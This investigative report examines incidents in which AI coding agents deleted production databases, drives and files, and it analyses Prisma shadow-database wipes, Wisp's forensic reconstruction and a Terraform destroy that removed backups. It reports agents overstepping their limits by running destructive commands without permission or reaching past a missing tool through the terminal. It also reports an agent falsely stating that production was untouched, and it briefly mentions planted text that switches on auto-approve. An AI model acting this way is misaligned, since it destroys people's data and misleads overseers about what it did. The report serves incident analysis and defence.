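No comparable report of GitHub Copilot emptying a database has come to light on GitHub's issue trackers or its community forum. In the closest case, Copilot renamed a column and no rows were lost. A user of Microsoft's SQL Server extension for the editor VS Code asked Copilot to rename a column in the extension's schema designer. Copilot asked which column the user meant, and the user confirmed `DateTypes.Id`. Copilot then looked for a tool that could run SQL but found only one for switching databases. It searched the computer for a command-line client and used it to rename the column in the live database on the user's machine. The user had expected a change in the designer and wanted a warning before any change to the database itself.

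SQL Server's rename command keeps the column's values, so this was safer than the Prisma push that would delete the shop's phone numbers. But Copilot had worked around a missing tool by using the terminal, where it could also have run a `DROP`.

Users have reported Copilot deleting files. *Your AI coding agent can delete your files*, a list of such incidents by yurukusa from around June 2026, describes a post on GitHub's community forum about an agent that ran `rmdir /s /q`, a Windows command that deletes a folder and its contents without asking. It erased an entire D: drive with ten years of photos and video. In *GitHub Copilot Agent Mode*, from July 2025, anchildress1 gives a first-hand account of losing stored secrets, such as passwords and keys, while away from the computer.

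Yurukusa's list is useful for finding cases but should be checked against the original posts. In May 2026, a Cursor agent wiped part of a production server. Yurukusa says the agent deleted a database, but the original thread, *Production Data Loss Incident Caused by Cursor Agent Shell Command*, says only that the server's SQL and MySQL services were "impacted". Yurukusa also promotes a free tool for blocking such commands.

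The lack of Copilot database reports is weak evidence that Copilot is safer. Cursor collects bug reports in one forum, while complaints about Copilot may end up in an extension's issue tracker, on the community forum or on a personal blog. People rarely catalogue losses of development data for any product. Copilot also has an auto-approve setting, and yurukusa notes a 2025 security flaw that let an attacker turn it on by planting text. An agent that can erase a drive through the terminal can also use it to erase a database.

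### How far back the reports go

The earliest deletion in yurukusa's list dates from about November 2024, judging by the identifier of the original post. In that case, the agent in Windsurf, another AI code editor, said it would remove a file with `git rm`, which leaves any committed version in Git's history. It then ran `rm` without permission and permanently deleted the file. The oldest such thread on Cursor's forum is probably *cursor_ai Agent used rm -rf to delete files from a parallel subdirectory*, in which an agent deleted files from an unrelated folder. Neither report involves a database.

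The public record of database losses seems to begin in the spring of 2025 with the `rm *db` thread, a few months before Lemkin's loss. There may well have been earlier cases that nobody posted, but Cursor's agent gained access to the command line only in November 2024, so it had little time to wipe anything that year. Reports of file deletions continued into the second half of 2026. In *Agent wiped D*, a Cursor user asked the agent to delete some downloads and lost about 80 GB from a drive.

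### What support staff advise

Cursor's staff and the forum's regulars mostly recommend changes on the user's side. The table compares their usual advice with what happened in the three main Cursor threads.

| Advice | `rm *db` | Reset after the 409 error | `meteor reset` |
|---|---|---|---|
| A written rule | No sign that the user had one | The user had one, and it failed | The user had one, and it failed |
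| Approval for every command | Would have shown the deletion | Would have shown the reset | Would have shown the banned command |
| File-deletion protection | Probably no help against a terminal command | No help | No help |
| A read-only database account | No help, since the command deletes files | Would have blocked the reset | No help, since the command deletes the database's files |
| A recent backup | Would have restored the data | Would have restored the data | The user's was a few weeks old |

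Approval settings come up most often. After a misquoted Windows command deleted a user's files in mid-2026, the reply in *Serious data loss after Cursor Agent mis-executed rmdir /s /q on Windows* recommended setting Cursor to ask every time and avoiding a broad list of pre-approved commands. This would give an attentive user a chance to refuse `meteor reset`. But an agent may run hundreds of commands in a session, and people stop reading the prompts. *Don’t Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) describes users who tire of approving actions and end up auto-approving everything. Even kutu95, who had learned to review every database command, worried about allowing a reset by mistake.

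The advice about file-deletion protection was misleading. By June 2025, a reply in *Cursor YOLO deleted everything in my computer* said that this setting and a related one for files outside the project should help avoid most such losses. By mid-July, *Delete file protection doesn't protect agent use system commands to delete files* had reported that an agent could bypass the protection with an ordinary PowerShell command. A few weeks later, Sanjeed5 still recommended it to Per_Swede in response to a database reset that it had little chance of stopping.

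Later replies were more open about the limits of these protections. One in *Cursor deleted all my files and programs on windows 2 times* explained that both protections cover only Cursor's built-in tools and that terminal commands can bypass them. A 2026 reply in *Critical incident* added that Cursor had a sandbox on macOS but no equivalent on Windows, where an approved command could access anything the user could. The person who lost the D: drive had switched on both protections and reasonably expected them to prevent the loss.

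Few replies offered a product fix. After the May 2026 server incident, Cursor said its engineers were "actively working on improved safety guardrails", asked for the exact command and the auto-run setting, and gave an email address for the compensation claim. The mid-2026 reply about the misquoted command gave no timeline. Cursor made Auto-review its recommended default sixteen days after the server incident, but neither thread links this change to the incident.

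Cursor and Google were also less able to help with recovery than Replit, which hosts its customers' databases. In *LOL, "I have some concerning news about your existing data"... Database gone*, someone could point the user to Replit's recovery history. A Cursor user has to ask the company that hosts the database or, if the data was in a file on a laptop, look for a backup.

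## Production databases emptied by Prisma and Drizzle commands

Guitarfire and several other forum users never posted the command that emptied their databases, so the cause is partly guesswork. Prisma and Drizzle losses are easier to trace because the tools' makers document what each command deletes. In two reports, an agent ran the destructive command against a production database. In a third, an agent's change caused a problem, and the user lost the data while trying to fix it.

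### One new field and 87 dropped tables

A user asked Claude Code to add one field to a schema, and the agent dropped 87 tables. The incident was reported in issue 36183 on Claude Code's GitHub tracker, but this account comes from Prisma, in Madden's July 2026 blog post blaming database tools for such losses. Madden says the problem began with a schema warning and that the project's `.env` file pointed at the production database. Madden presents the case as an example of an agent following a tool's error message, but doesn't name the tool or the flag, or say whether the user recovered the data.

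Prisma's error messages often include the flag that skips the warning, as in "Use --force to run this command without user interaction." According to Madden, the agent adds the flag because it is the quickest way to get "a green exit code", the signal a program gives when it finishes successfully.

A force flag alone doesn't explain the loss of 87 tables, though. If the schema in the code matched the database except for the new field, a push would have added one column and left everything else alone. Each of the likely commands would have needed different conditions to do this much damage:

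| Command | What it would take to drop 87 tables |
|---|---|
| `prisma migrate reset --force` | Nothing more, since it drops everything |
| `prisma db push --force-reset` | Nothing more, since it empties the database before applying the schema |
| `prisma db push --accept-data-loss` | A schema in the code that leaves out those 87 tables |
| `drizzle-kit push --force` | A schema in the code that leaves out those 87 tables |

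The code might well have left out the tables if the `.env` file pointed to a database that several apps shared or that belonged to another project. A reset is just as plausible. A push can't add a required column to a table that already has rows if it has no value to put in them. Emptying the database first avoids this problem and is normal with test data, which the agent may have believed it was using.

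Madden complains that the tool did not check whether the address led to production. A connection string has no field for that information, so a tool would have to get it from somewhere else. The agent could have found out more easily by reading the host's name in `.env`, counting the rows in a few tables, or asking the user.

### The Supabase loss of July 2026

There is more detail about a loss that a developer reported on Reddit under the name Alone_Ad_3375. The developer had decided to try Claude Code after hearing a lot about it, and wrote that it wiped the entire database within ten minutes. The agent was running Claude Opus 5 in a mode called ultracode. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026), an entry in a public catalogue of harms involving AI, this happened on 28 July 2026. (One of the reports collected there gives early August, but the Russian press had covered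 the loss by 30 July.)

The fullest account is Antipov (2026), *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, which is based on the Reddit post. The developer was reworking the comparison pages of a personal website. They connected the agent directly to the site's live Supabase database and let it explore the code on GitHub, run commands, and fix schema and content problems on its own. The agent wrote some temporary TypeScript files, ran several Prisma commands, and then ran `prisma migrate diff` with the production address as the `--shadow-database-url`. Prisma wiped the database and began to rebuild it from the project's migrations folder, which was out of date.

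Prisma's `migrate diff` command prints the difference between two schemas without changing either one. Each side of the comparison can be a database, a schema file or a folder of migrations. A migrations folder contains instructions for changing a database but no description of the result, so Prisma has to run the instructions somewhere to find out what they produce. Prisma's *About the shadow database* explains that `migrate diff` therefore needs a shadow database whenever one side of the comparison is a migrations folder.

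The shadow database also has to be empty at the start, since the first migration usually creates tables and would fail if they already existed. Suppose the shop's migrations folder contains two files. The first creates the `customers` table with an `id` and a `name`, and the second adds `phone`. Somebody later added an `orders` table with a push, which left no migration. When Prisma needs to know what the folder produces, it deletes everything in the shadow database, runs the two files and reads off the resulting structure. If the agent has given the live database's address for the shadow database, the shop's data goes through these stages:

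| Table | Before | After the wipe | After the two migrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| `customers` | 3 rows | No table | A table with no rows |
| `orders` | 40 rows | No table | No table |

Prisma empties the shadow database without asking for confirmation, because a shadow database isn't supposed to contain anything worth keeping. On a developer's own computer, `prisma migrate dev` usually creates the shadow database under a new name and deletes it afterwards, so the developer may never notice it. Some hosting companies don't let customers create and drop databases with SQL. The developer then has to create a second database by hand and give Prisma its address, and Prisma empties that database at the start of each run. The manual warns against using the main database's address for this, "as that might delete all the data in your database", and the manual for version 7 repeats the warning.

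Prisma 7 removed the `--shadow-database-url` option from `migrate diff`, so a developer or agent can no longer put a shadow database's address in the command. The Supabase project was therefore probably using version 6 or earlier. In version 7, the address goes in a configuration file, where somebody can still enter the wrong one.

### The evidence and the recovery

The account of the Supabase loss is based on the developer's post and the agent's messages. Neither Antipov nor the AI Incident Database reports confirmation from Anthropic or Supabase. Madden mentions what is almost certainly the same case, a production database at Supabase that was found empty ten minutes into an agent session in late July. Madden uses it to illustrate the danger of shadow databases, so Prisma evidently finds the explanation credible, but Madden's post cites messages on X and no investigation.

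The state of the database afterwards supports the agent's account of the command. The wipe affected all 22 tables, but only two, `BlogPost` and `ApiKey`, disappeared. According to Antipov, the outdated migrations had never included those two. Rebuilding the database from the old folder would therefore have left them out, for the same reason that the shop lost its `orders` table. If the agent had truncated the tables, all 22 would still have been there. The agent's account also fits Prisma's manual, whereas the Replit agent's account of its push contradicted itself.

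The agent also reported the loss quickly. Antipov describes ordinary progress reports, then a message that the agent had to stop and check for damage. The agent then told the developer that the database was gone and that the agent was to blame. There is no sign that the developer had to press for this, as Lemkin did.

The developer lost nearly 130 entries about tools, 21 comparison configurations, and the site's users, reviews and likes. They recovered part of this from backups and some of the rest from copies elsewhere. The AI Incident Database says the developer recovered or rebuilt most of the content. Neither source identifies what was lost for good. Without a backup, reviews and likes would be the hardest to replace because they came from visitors.

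Antipov concludes that the agent had too much access and recommends separate test databases, read-only access by default, and manual confirmation for dangerous commands. Read-only access would have prevented the wipe. Manual confirmation is less reliable because a person could easily mistake `migrate diff` for a safety measure in an approval prompt. A careful developer might use that command for a dry run, a preview of changes before they are applied, which Antipov also recommends. There is also no sign that the command triggered the consent check that Prisma (2025) had introduced for agents running commands like `prisma migrate reset --force`.

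### The same mistake without a named agent

Between May and July 2026, at least four users of Railway, which hosts apps and databases, reported that the same option had wiped their production databases, but none mentioned an agent.

*Production Postgres tables missing after Prisma shadow DB command* (bushmasterhtps, 2026) describes the loss of about nine months of task records that a department used for its reports. The command compared the project's migrations folder with its schema file. Both were on the developer's computer, so the only database involved was the one that Prisma wiped. The command gave that database's address as `$DATABASE_URL`, a variable that the computer replaces with the real address when the command runs. Even someone who read the whole line before approving it would have had to know the variable's value to tell which database the command would use.

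Two weeks later, on 22 May, *Production Data Loss* (yura250292, 2026) reported an empty production database and a complete outage. The only backup dated from after the wipe, so it was empty too. In July, *Production PostgreSQL data wiped* (yousefnijim, 2026) described a database that had all 37 tables with the right structure but no rows. The tables had held the records of about 31 users and 22 businesses, along with their orders. Around the same time, *Production database dropped by shadow-database-url mistake* (azarapersi) reported that a live business's database had no tables. Both databases may have lost their tables, and yousefnijim's app may then have rebuilt them, since many apps run their migrations each time they start.

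Railway told all four users that it doesn't restore data after an action by the user, and advised them to turn on backups in future. One of them, bushmasterhtps, then asked for logs that might show whether something had dropped or truncated the tables. Railway replied that it didn't manage the databases and had no such logs to provide. The users' explanations are therefore about as well supported as the one for the Supabase loss. They know which command ran and what the database looked like afterwards, and Prisma's manual links the command to that result.

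These reports suggest that a person can make this mistake without an agent's help. The evidence is strongest for azarapersi, who wrote "I ran" the command, and yousefnijim also described it as the team's own error. The other two didn't say who or what ran it. Any of the four could have copied the command from a chatbot's answer, and an agent could have run it in one or two cases without the user thinking to mention it. But the command is just as dangerous when a person runs it, and an agent with a typical developer's judgement could plausibly make the same error.

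### An agent's push and a user's repair

An Antigravity user who lost about 800,000 records in early 2026 was using an agent, but the tables disappeared after a step the agent didn't run. This account comes from the user's own request for help, which includes no commands or logs.

| Step | Who did it | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| A push to the database | The agent | Schema drift |
| An attempt to undo the push | The user | A broken schema |
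| A reset to clear the drift | Nobody, because the user refused | No change |
| A new address in Prisma's settings | The user | Every table gone |
| A restore from that morning's backup | The user | An error, and no restored data |

The agent's push changed the database without recording a migration, so Prisma then found drift. The user thought the push had been a mistake and tried to reverse it, which made matters worse. "The system" then suggested a reset. This was probably the usual prompt from `prisma migrate dev`, though the agent may have been repeating Prisma's message. Prisma's *Limitations and known issues* reserves `migrate dev` for development, but somebody had apparently run it against a database with live users.

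The user saw the danger and refused. Others have lost data at this stage. In *Data lost*, Railway customer qavaeat (2026) reported running `prisma migrate dev` on 16 July 2026 and finding the users, orders and payments tables empty. qavaeat hadn't seen an error but believed that Prisma had detected drift and that a reset had followed.

Instead of resetting, the Antigravity user tried baselining, which tells Prisma to treat certain migrations as already applied. This was sensible because it changes Prisma's records and leaves the data alone. The command for it, `prisma migrate resolve`, doesn't use a shadow database, but the user was prompted for a shadow database address during the work, so they had probably run `migrate dev` or `migrate diff` as well. When Prisma lacks permission to create a shadow database, it stops with an error, and the manual suggests configuring one by hand.

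The user then "temporarily changed the Prisma connection URL". Soon afterwards, people using the app reported missing tables, and the user checked the database and found that all the tables were gone. Prisma most likely treated the live database as the shadow database and wiped it, but this is an inference, because the user didn't say in the post which address went into which setting. The app may instead have started using a different, empty database, although the user said they had checked directly.

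The user had a backup from about ten o'clock that morning and tried to restore it to a separate environment, but the restore stopped with an error. The user ends the post by asking for advice and doesn't say whether a later attempt succeeded.

As far as the user reported, Antigravity's push deleted nothing, and the 800,000 records were still there when the user turned down the reset. But the push created the problem that led the user to work on the shadow database that morning. The agent would bear more responsibility if it had also told the user which address to enter, but the user wrote only "it prompted me", which could refer to Prisma or to the agent. There is no such uncertainty in the Supabase loss, where the developer reported that the agent both chose the address and ran the command.

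### Prisma's case against its older tools

Madden calls these losses "tool failures" and argues that the makers of database tools have for decades expected users to know what they are doing and blamed them for any loss. New users have always fallen into the resulting traps, and agents fall into them faster. The Railway reports support this argument better than Madden's own examples do, because they involve the same trap but no known agent.

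Madden concludes that better warnings won't help and that the dangerous commands should be removed. In Prisma 8, the developer describes the tables and fields the app needs in a file called a contract, and Prisma changes the database to match. Prisma 8 has no reset command and no flag that empties the database first.

Version 8 also has no shadow database. Earlier versions used one to run the old migrations and see what those produced. Version 8 plans a migration by comparing the contract the database matches now with the contract the developer wants. It can do this without connecting to any database, so there is no address to get wrong. With version 8, the agent couldn't have wiped the website developer's database the way it did, and the Antigravity user wouldn't have been asked for a shadow address.

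Prisma 8 also stores a marker in each database that records which version of the contract the database matches. Each migration specifies a starting version, and Prisma does not run it on a database with a different marker. Individual steps have checks before and after they run. For example, a step that adds a `phone` column first confirms that the column is missing and afterwards that it exists. Prisma labels any step that would destroy data as destructive, so that a reviewer or an automatic check can find it.

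The marker won't always stop a migration when the `.env` file leads to the wrong database, although Madden claims it will. It records a version of the contract and doesn't distinguish development from production. If the shop's two databases are both up to date, they match the same version, and a migration meant for one will run on the other. This would do less damage than a reset, because the migration would make only the changes in its plan. But if the plan included dropping the `phone` column, the shop would lose its customers' numbers.

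The replacement for push, called `db update`, has a similar weakness. When a change would destroy data, the command asks for confirmation. If there is nobody to ask, it refuses to continue and lists each operation that would cause a loss. A `-y` flag accepts them. Madden compares the old flags to blank cheques and says that `-y` covers only the operations in the current plan. This is an improvement, mainly because an agent that reads the list may notice that something is wrong. But an agent that adds `-y` the first time accepts the plan without having seen it, even if it would drop 87 tables.

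It is unclear whether version 8 would have saved those 87 tables. If the agent in issue 36183 used a reset, it could not have run that command in version 8, which removes it. If it pushed a schema that left the tables out, `db update` would have stopped and listed them, and the outcome would have depended on what the agent did next. If it used Drizzle, upgrading Prisma would have made no difference.

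Prisma has also rewritten the error messages that used to suggest a reset. In version 8, when no migration leads from the database's current state to the one the developer wants, the message gives the commands to plan and run the missing migration. Madden says the suggested fixes are safe on both development and production databases. This may be the most useful change for agents, because if they tend to do what error messages suggest, a safe suggestion helps more than a warning they can switch off.

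Projects will take time to benefit from any of this. Madden wrote in July 2026 that version 8 was already the default for new installations, although an undated Prisma tutorial describes it as a release candidate, a version still awaiting final approval. Version 8 lacked some of version 7's features, and Prisma still fully supports version 7. An existing project keeps its old commands until somebody upgrades it, and the owner of a small, working website has little reason to upgrade.

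### An agent that holds the password

The main reply to Madden is that an agent doesn't need a reset command to empty a database. With the password, it can connect directly and send any SQL the account allows. Madden concedes this, writing, "No tool can physically stop a process that holds those keys". Madden also acknowledges that many people give their agents the production password for convenience, especially on small projects.

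The agent in the Supabase loss was already writing its own TypeScript files, and a short one could have connected to the database and dropped every table without using Prisma's migration commands. Prisma 8 can check an app's queries and block a `DELETE` that has no condition, but only if they pass through Prisma, so a script that used a different library would avoid the check. Prisma can detect afterwards that the database's structure was changed outside Prisma, but this would not recover the rows.

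This limits Madden's argument but doesn't refute it. In the Supabase case, nothing suggests the agent was trying to delete the data. It ran a command that normally just prints a comparison, but supplied the wrong address. Removing the shadow database prevents that accident even if the agent has the password. It helps much less when an agent has decided it needs an empty database. When Copilot found no suitable tool, it looked for another way to run SQL, and an agent might respond to a missing reset command in the same way. Madden's phrase "tool failures" also leaves out the person who handed over the password, who bears some of the blame.

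Madden's longer-term answer is to keep the password away from the agent altogether. In July 2026 Prisma was planning a service called the Prisma Migration Runner, which would run migrations remotely, but only for databases that Prisma hosts. The agent would request migrations with a token and never see the database's address or password. The service could first test a migration on a copy of the production database, and it would make a backup immediately before the real run. An agent could presumably still request a migration that dropped a table, but the backup would contain the table as it was moments earlier. The service would not have helped Supabase or Railway customers unless they moved their databases to Prisma.

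## How one team traced a wiped Postgres database to its agent

Unlike the Railway users who wiped their databases with Prisma's shadow-database option, Wisp, a company that makes software for publishing blogs, did not know at first what had emptied its production database. Wisp's *How to Forensically Investigate a Database Wipe*, published on 10 July 2026, describes how the team traced the loss to a Claude Code session. Wisp quotes a few query results and lines from the session but not the full records, and it cites no outside confirmation. The post also advertises Wisp's product and recommends another company's audit software.

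### An empty database and no error

A returning user logged in and received a brand-new account. The app kept working because the tables it expected were still there. It found no record of the user, so it created one. (After the same mistake, bushmasterhtps had no application tables left, and the app went down.)

Wisp's staff searched the application logs for a mass deletion, then checked recent code releases and scheduled jobs, but found nothing. Application logs record what the app does, so they would normally miss a command run from a developer's computer.

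The team then counted the rows in each important table. The `User` table had three, all created when people logged in again after the suspected time of the loss, so no earlier accounts had survived.

### Deleted rows or new tables

The team next asked whether something had deleted the rows or replaced the tables. PostgreSQL keeps statistics on each table that help answer this. `n_tup_ins` counts the rows ever inserted, `n_tup_del` counts the rows ever deleted, and `reltuples` estimates how many rows the table has now. PostgreSQL updates that estimate when it vacuums the table (clears out deleted rows) or analyzes it (samples its contents). According to PostgreSQL's documentation, a value of −1 means that neither has happened yet.

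Suppose the shop from the earlier examples has added 1,000 customers over the years and removed 20, so 980 remain. The table shows what the statistics would be after three ways of emptying `customers`:

| Event | Rows inserted | Rows deleted | Estimated rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the loss | 1,000 | 20 | 980 |
| `DELETE` with no condition | 1,000 | 1,000 | 980, then 0 after a vacuum |
| `TRUNCATE` | 1,000 | 20 | −1 |
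| `DROP`, then `CREATE` | 0 | 0 | −1 |

A `DELETE` of 980 rows adds 980 to the table's count of deleted rows. A `DROP` removes the table along with its statistics, so a new table with the same name starts from zero. At Wisp, the deletion counts were near zero and every important table had a row-count estimate of −1, so Wisp concluded that something had dropped and recreated the tables.

Those two results rule out an ordinary `DELETE` but not a `TRUNCATE`. In *BUG #8681*, Chakkarwar (2013) reported inserting 100 rows, deleting two, truncating the table and inserting 20 more. The statistics then showed 120 insertions, two deletions and 20 current rows, which left 98 rows unaccounted for. Tom Lane, a PostgreSQL developer, replied that this was intentional because `TRUNCATE` doesn't scan the rows it removes and so can't count them. The behaviour hasn't changed since. In *Add pgstat test for reset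 of dead/live counters with table truncation*, Paquier (2026) added a test confirming that truncation resets the counts of current rows and leaves the other counts unchanged.

The estimate of −1 has the same weakness. Lane's *Redefine pg_class.reltuples to be -1 before the first VACUUM or ANALYZE* introduced that value for new tables, but the code also sets it when an existing table gets new, empty storage, as in a truncation.

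The count of inserted rows could have shown whether the data was lost to a truncation or a drop. If three customers sign up again after the loss, the shop's count will be 1,003 after a truncation but only 3 after a drop. Wisp's published query retrieves this number, but the post doesn't include the result.

A low deletion count can also result from a crash or a point-in-time recovery, because the server then resets all these counters, according to PostgreSQL's *The Cumulative Statistics System*. If the shop's server crashed after a mass `DELETE`, the deletion count would return to zero. The row estimate helps here because PostgreSQL stores it separately, and a crash wouldn't change it from 980 to −1.

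### Narrowing the search to Prisma

Prisma records the migrations it has applied in a table called `_prisma_migrations`. At Wisp this table was missing. Neither `DELETE` nor `TRUNCATE` removes a table, so its absence was the team's best evidence that something had dropped the old tables.

Wisp treats the missing table as a sign of a schema reset in general, but the table's absence also helps narrow down which command ran. `prisma migrate reset` finishes by reapplying the migrations, which would recreate the table. More likely commands are ones that rebuild tables without recording migrations, such as `prisma db push --force-reset` or a command that uses the database as a shadow database.

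A repair can easily destroy this evidence. When yousefnijim examined a Railway database after a shadow-database wipe, the migration table listed all 44 migrations as applied, probably because the app or a person had rerun them. In bushmasterhtps's database, the table contained only a failed migration from after the loss. An investigator who applied Wisp's test to either database would have found the table present and might have wrongly ruled out a wipe.

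The team also noticed that an internal agent framework's tables still held months of data. These tables were in the same database, but in a separate PostgreSQL schema (a section of the database) that Prisma didn't manage. Every schema that Prisma managed had lost its contents. A command to drop the whole database would have destroyed the framework's tables too.

A person or a script could have dropped and recreated the same tables with ordinary SQL, so Wisp went too far in concluding that "only a Prisma CLI command" could have caused this pattern. But Prisma's commands work within those boundaries by default, so they were the obvious place to look. The surviving data also shows that the app hadn't just connected to a different, empty database, a possibility Wisp doesn't discuss.

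Before looking at individual developers' sessions, the team checked its automated systems. The scripts that update the production database contained only `prisma migrate deploy`, which applies pending migrations, and `prisma migrate status`, which reports on them. A successful deploy would have left entries in the migration record. The hosting company's audit logs showed no restore, recovery or maintenance during the period.

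### An old password in a spare working copy

A Prisma command could have reached production only with the right connection string, so the team searched its code and working copies for stored ones. They found one on a developer's computer, in the Git worktree (a second working folder attached to the same repository) where the agent was running. Someone had created the worktree for an earlier debugging session and left behind a `.env` file with the password of the production database's owner.

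Wisp writes that the agent never sought out the password and "just inherited what was in scope". Wisp's companion post, *How to Give Claude Code Production Access Without Destroying Your Database*, adds that the agent couldn't have known that the difference between staging and production mattered. But the published command refers to the database as `$PROD`, and the agent's next message calls it "Prod". Unless Wisp changed these names before publication, the agent apparently knew which database it was using and misunderstood what the command would do to it.

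Wisp now gives agents a read-only database account by default, which would have blocked this wipe, and keeps the owner's password outside the working folder. The post also recommends running each session in a worktree with a clean `.env` file. The clean file is the important part, because the wipe started in a worktree. Wisp's new written rules are less reliable because they require approval for `prisma db reset`, which isn't a Prisma command, and don't mention the real one, `prisma migrate reset`.

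### The command in the transcript

Claude Code saves a transcript of each session on the user's computer, including the messages, the tool calls (commands and other actions the agent requested) and their results. The developer's computer had nearly 2,000 of these files. The team searched them for destructive Prisma commands and found one file last modified during the incident. It came from a session in the worktree with the production password.

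Wisp was luckier in its search than it acknowledges. The search pattern it published covers `db push`, `migrate reset`, `migrate dev` and some force flags, but not the command that wiped the database, so the file must have matched because of other text in the session.

According to Wisp, the agent ran `prisma migrate diff` to compare the migrations folder with the production database. It gave `$PROD` as the address of both the production database and the shadow database, so Prisma wiped the live tables and rebuilt them from the migrations, as in the Supabase loss.

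Shortly before running the command, the agent wrote, "Read-only checks only: no edits, no writes." Afterwards it reported, "Prod is completely healthy. No changes made: all read-only." Wisp doesn't publish the command's output, but it may well have supported this conclusion, because Prisma would have found no difference if it rebuilt production from the migrations before comparing the two.

Wisp advises investigators to read the transcript instead of asking the agent to explain itself. Its own case supports this, since the agent's report was wrong but the command recorded just before it showed what had happened. The agent's statement of intent is also better evidence than the Replit agent's confession, because the agent made it before anyone had accused it of anything. Wisp also writes that the agent "genuinely believed" the command was safe. The transcript shows only that the agent generated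 text saying so, though a mistake is still the most plausible explanation.

Wisp doesn't quote the developer's request, so readers can't tell how much of this the agent did without being told to. *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (2026), a forensic study of the agent OpenClaw, proposes tracing each action back through the transcript and classifying it as directly instructed, derived from an ambiguous instruction, started by the agent, or indeterminate. If the developer asked for a read-only check of production, the agent was following an instruction to check and chose only the command. The study adds that even a complete record of the inputs can't guarantee a single explanation, because a model may respond differently to the same input.

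### The 72-second gap

The transcript dates the command to 14:32:39 UTC. The earliest new row in `User` dates from 14:33:51, 72 seconds later. Wisp says this match made its reconstruction "certain".

The first surviving row is good evidence of when the wipe happened, but how good depends on the app's traffic. A wipe erases every earlier row, so the first surviving row shows only that the wipe happened before it. If the wipe had happened an hour earlier and returning users arrived at random, one every ten minutes on average, the chance that nobody would create an account during that hour is e⁻⁶, or about 0.25%. With one user every two hours, it is about 61%. Wisp doesn't report its traffic.

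The gap can be long on a quieter system. The oldest user record in bushmasterhtps's database dates from 85 minutes after the failed migration, which came after the wipe.

Wisp doesn't give the date of the incident in either post, or say whether it recovered any data. Both posts refer to a separate incident report for the technical details.

### If the transcript had been lost

Most of the investigation didn't need the transcript. The table lists the main rival explanations and the best evidence against each.

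| Explanation | Evidence against it |
|---|---|
| The app or a script deleted the rows | Few recorded deletions, and row estimates of −1 |
| Somebody truncated every table | The missing migration record |
| The app connected to an empty database | Months of surviving data in the same database |
| The host restored an old copy | The host's audit logs |
| An automated deploy or a `prisma migrate reset` | The missing migration record |
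| A `prisma db push --force-reset` | Only the transcript |
| A person ran the same `migrate diff` | Only the transcript |

Without the transcript, the team would still have known that something had recreated the tables, probably through Prisma, and that an agent had been working in a folder with the production password. It would have had strong reason to suspect the agent but no proof, and no record of the command's wording, the agent's stated purpose or the exact time. PostgreSQL can log the SQL it receives, but it doesn't log `DROP` statements by default. Even a full log would identify the sender only by account and network address, which may be the same for a developer and an agent on the developer's computer. A team in that position might never report that an agent caused the loss.

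The transcript is an ordinary text file, although Wisp calls it "immutable". Anthropic says file permissions are its only protection, so anyone with access to the developer's account could edit it. Claude Code deletes transcripts after 30 days by default, so the team had about a month to find the file unless it had changed that setting. Users can also delete transcripts sooner or stop the program from saving them.

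Anthropic keeps its own copy of session data. According to its *Data usage* policy, it keeps business customers' data for 30 days by default, though some organisations can arrange for no retention. For individual users who allow training on their data, the period is five years. A copy on Anthropic's servers would be harder for a customer to alter, but the policy doesn't describe a way to recover a lost transcript from it.

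Transcripts are also risky to publish. Claude Code saves whatever passes through its tools, so if the agent reads a `.env` file, any password in it goes into the transcript as plain text. A company that wants outsiders to check its account of the incident has to remove such details from the transcript first, and readers then have to trust that it removed nothing else.

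## PocketOS and DataTalks.Club: database and backups deleted together

In both cases, the agent deleted the rented infrastructure that held the database, rather than running a drop, truncate or reset inside the database itself. The customer's automatic backups disappeared at the same time. A read-only database account would have prevented Wisp's loss but not these two, because neither agent needed to log in to the database. The two cases are useful mainly for what they show about credentials and backups.

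### What a Terraform state file records

Alexey Grigorev founded DataTalks.Club, a community whose free online courses have drawn more than 100,000 people. Its course platform stored two and a half years of homework, projects and leaderboard entries in a PostgreSQL database on Amazon Web Services (AWS). Grigorev managed the database, servers and network with Terraform, a tool that creates cloud resources from a written description.

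Suppose the shop from the earlier examples describes one database in its Terraform files and calls it `shop`. AWS creates the database and gives it an identifier, such as `db-7F3K`. Terraform needs a record that `shop` refers to `db-7F3K`, or its next run would create a second database. According to HashiCorp's *Purpose of Terraform State*, Terraform can't work without this mapping between descriptions and real resources. Terraform keeps the mapping in a state file. HashiCorp's *State* gives the default as a local file named `terraform.tfstate` but recommends storing it online.

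Terraform's main commands all depend on that file. `terraform plan` lists the changes that would make the real resources match the description, and `terraform apply` makes those changes. `terraform destroy` deletes every resource that the state file lists. On a computer without the file, `apply` tries to create everything again and `destroy` deletes nothing.

### How the cleanup reached production

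Grigorev described what happened in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, a post from early March 2026, and in *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, a later interview with Rootly. On the evening of 26 February, he was using Claude Code on a new laptop to move the website of another project, AI Shipping Labs, to AWS. Claude Code advised him to give the new site its own Terraform setup, but he added it to the course platform's setup to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month.

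Grigorev thought he had stored the state file online, but it was still on his old computer. Terraform therefore planned to create about a hundred resources for a change that needed five or six. He was running Claude Code in the mode that skips approval prompts, so the agent was already applying the plan while he was still taking this in. By the time he stopped it, Terraform had created some duplicates.

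Grigorev asked the agent to work out which resources were new and delete only those. He told Rootly that he had also ordered it to leave production alone and to show him the list first. The agent began deleting duplicates one at a time with AWS's command-line tool. Meanwhile, he copied the Terraform folder from his old computer, including the state file, and pointed the agent to the archive so it could compare the two sets of resources. He believed the cleanup had finished, but it was still running. The agent unpacked the archive into the working folder, and the old state file replaced the new one.

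Some duplicates wouldn't delete cleanly, so the agent proposed `terraform destroy`. Terraform had created the resources, it reasoned, so removing them the same way "would be cleaner and simpler than through AWS CLI". Grigorev found this logical and let it continue. The effect of the command depended entirely on which state file was in the folder:

| State file in the folder | Resources it lists | What `terraform destroy` deletes |
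|---|---|---|
| None, as on the new laptop at first | None | Nothing |
| The new file, after the interrupted `apply` | The duplicates | The duplicates |
| The old file, from the archive | The course platform | The course platform |

Fortune (2026) attributed the loss to a small setup mistake on a new laptop, which explains the duplicate resources but not the deletion. While the old state file was missing, Terraform had no record of the production database, so `destroy` could not have deleted it. Restoring the file partway through the cleanup put the database at risk. The agent's suggestion to use `destroy` would have been a good one an hour earlier, before the file was restored.

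Terraform normally lists the resources it is about to destroy and waits for the user to type "yes", which gives the user one more chance to notice a mistake. Grigorev wrote in his timeline that an "auto-approve" command did the damage, so an option probably skipped the confirmation, much as a force flag does in Prisma. He hasn't published the session transcript, which might show whether the list appeared and whether the agent had compared the files as he intended.

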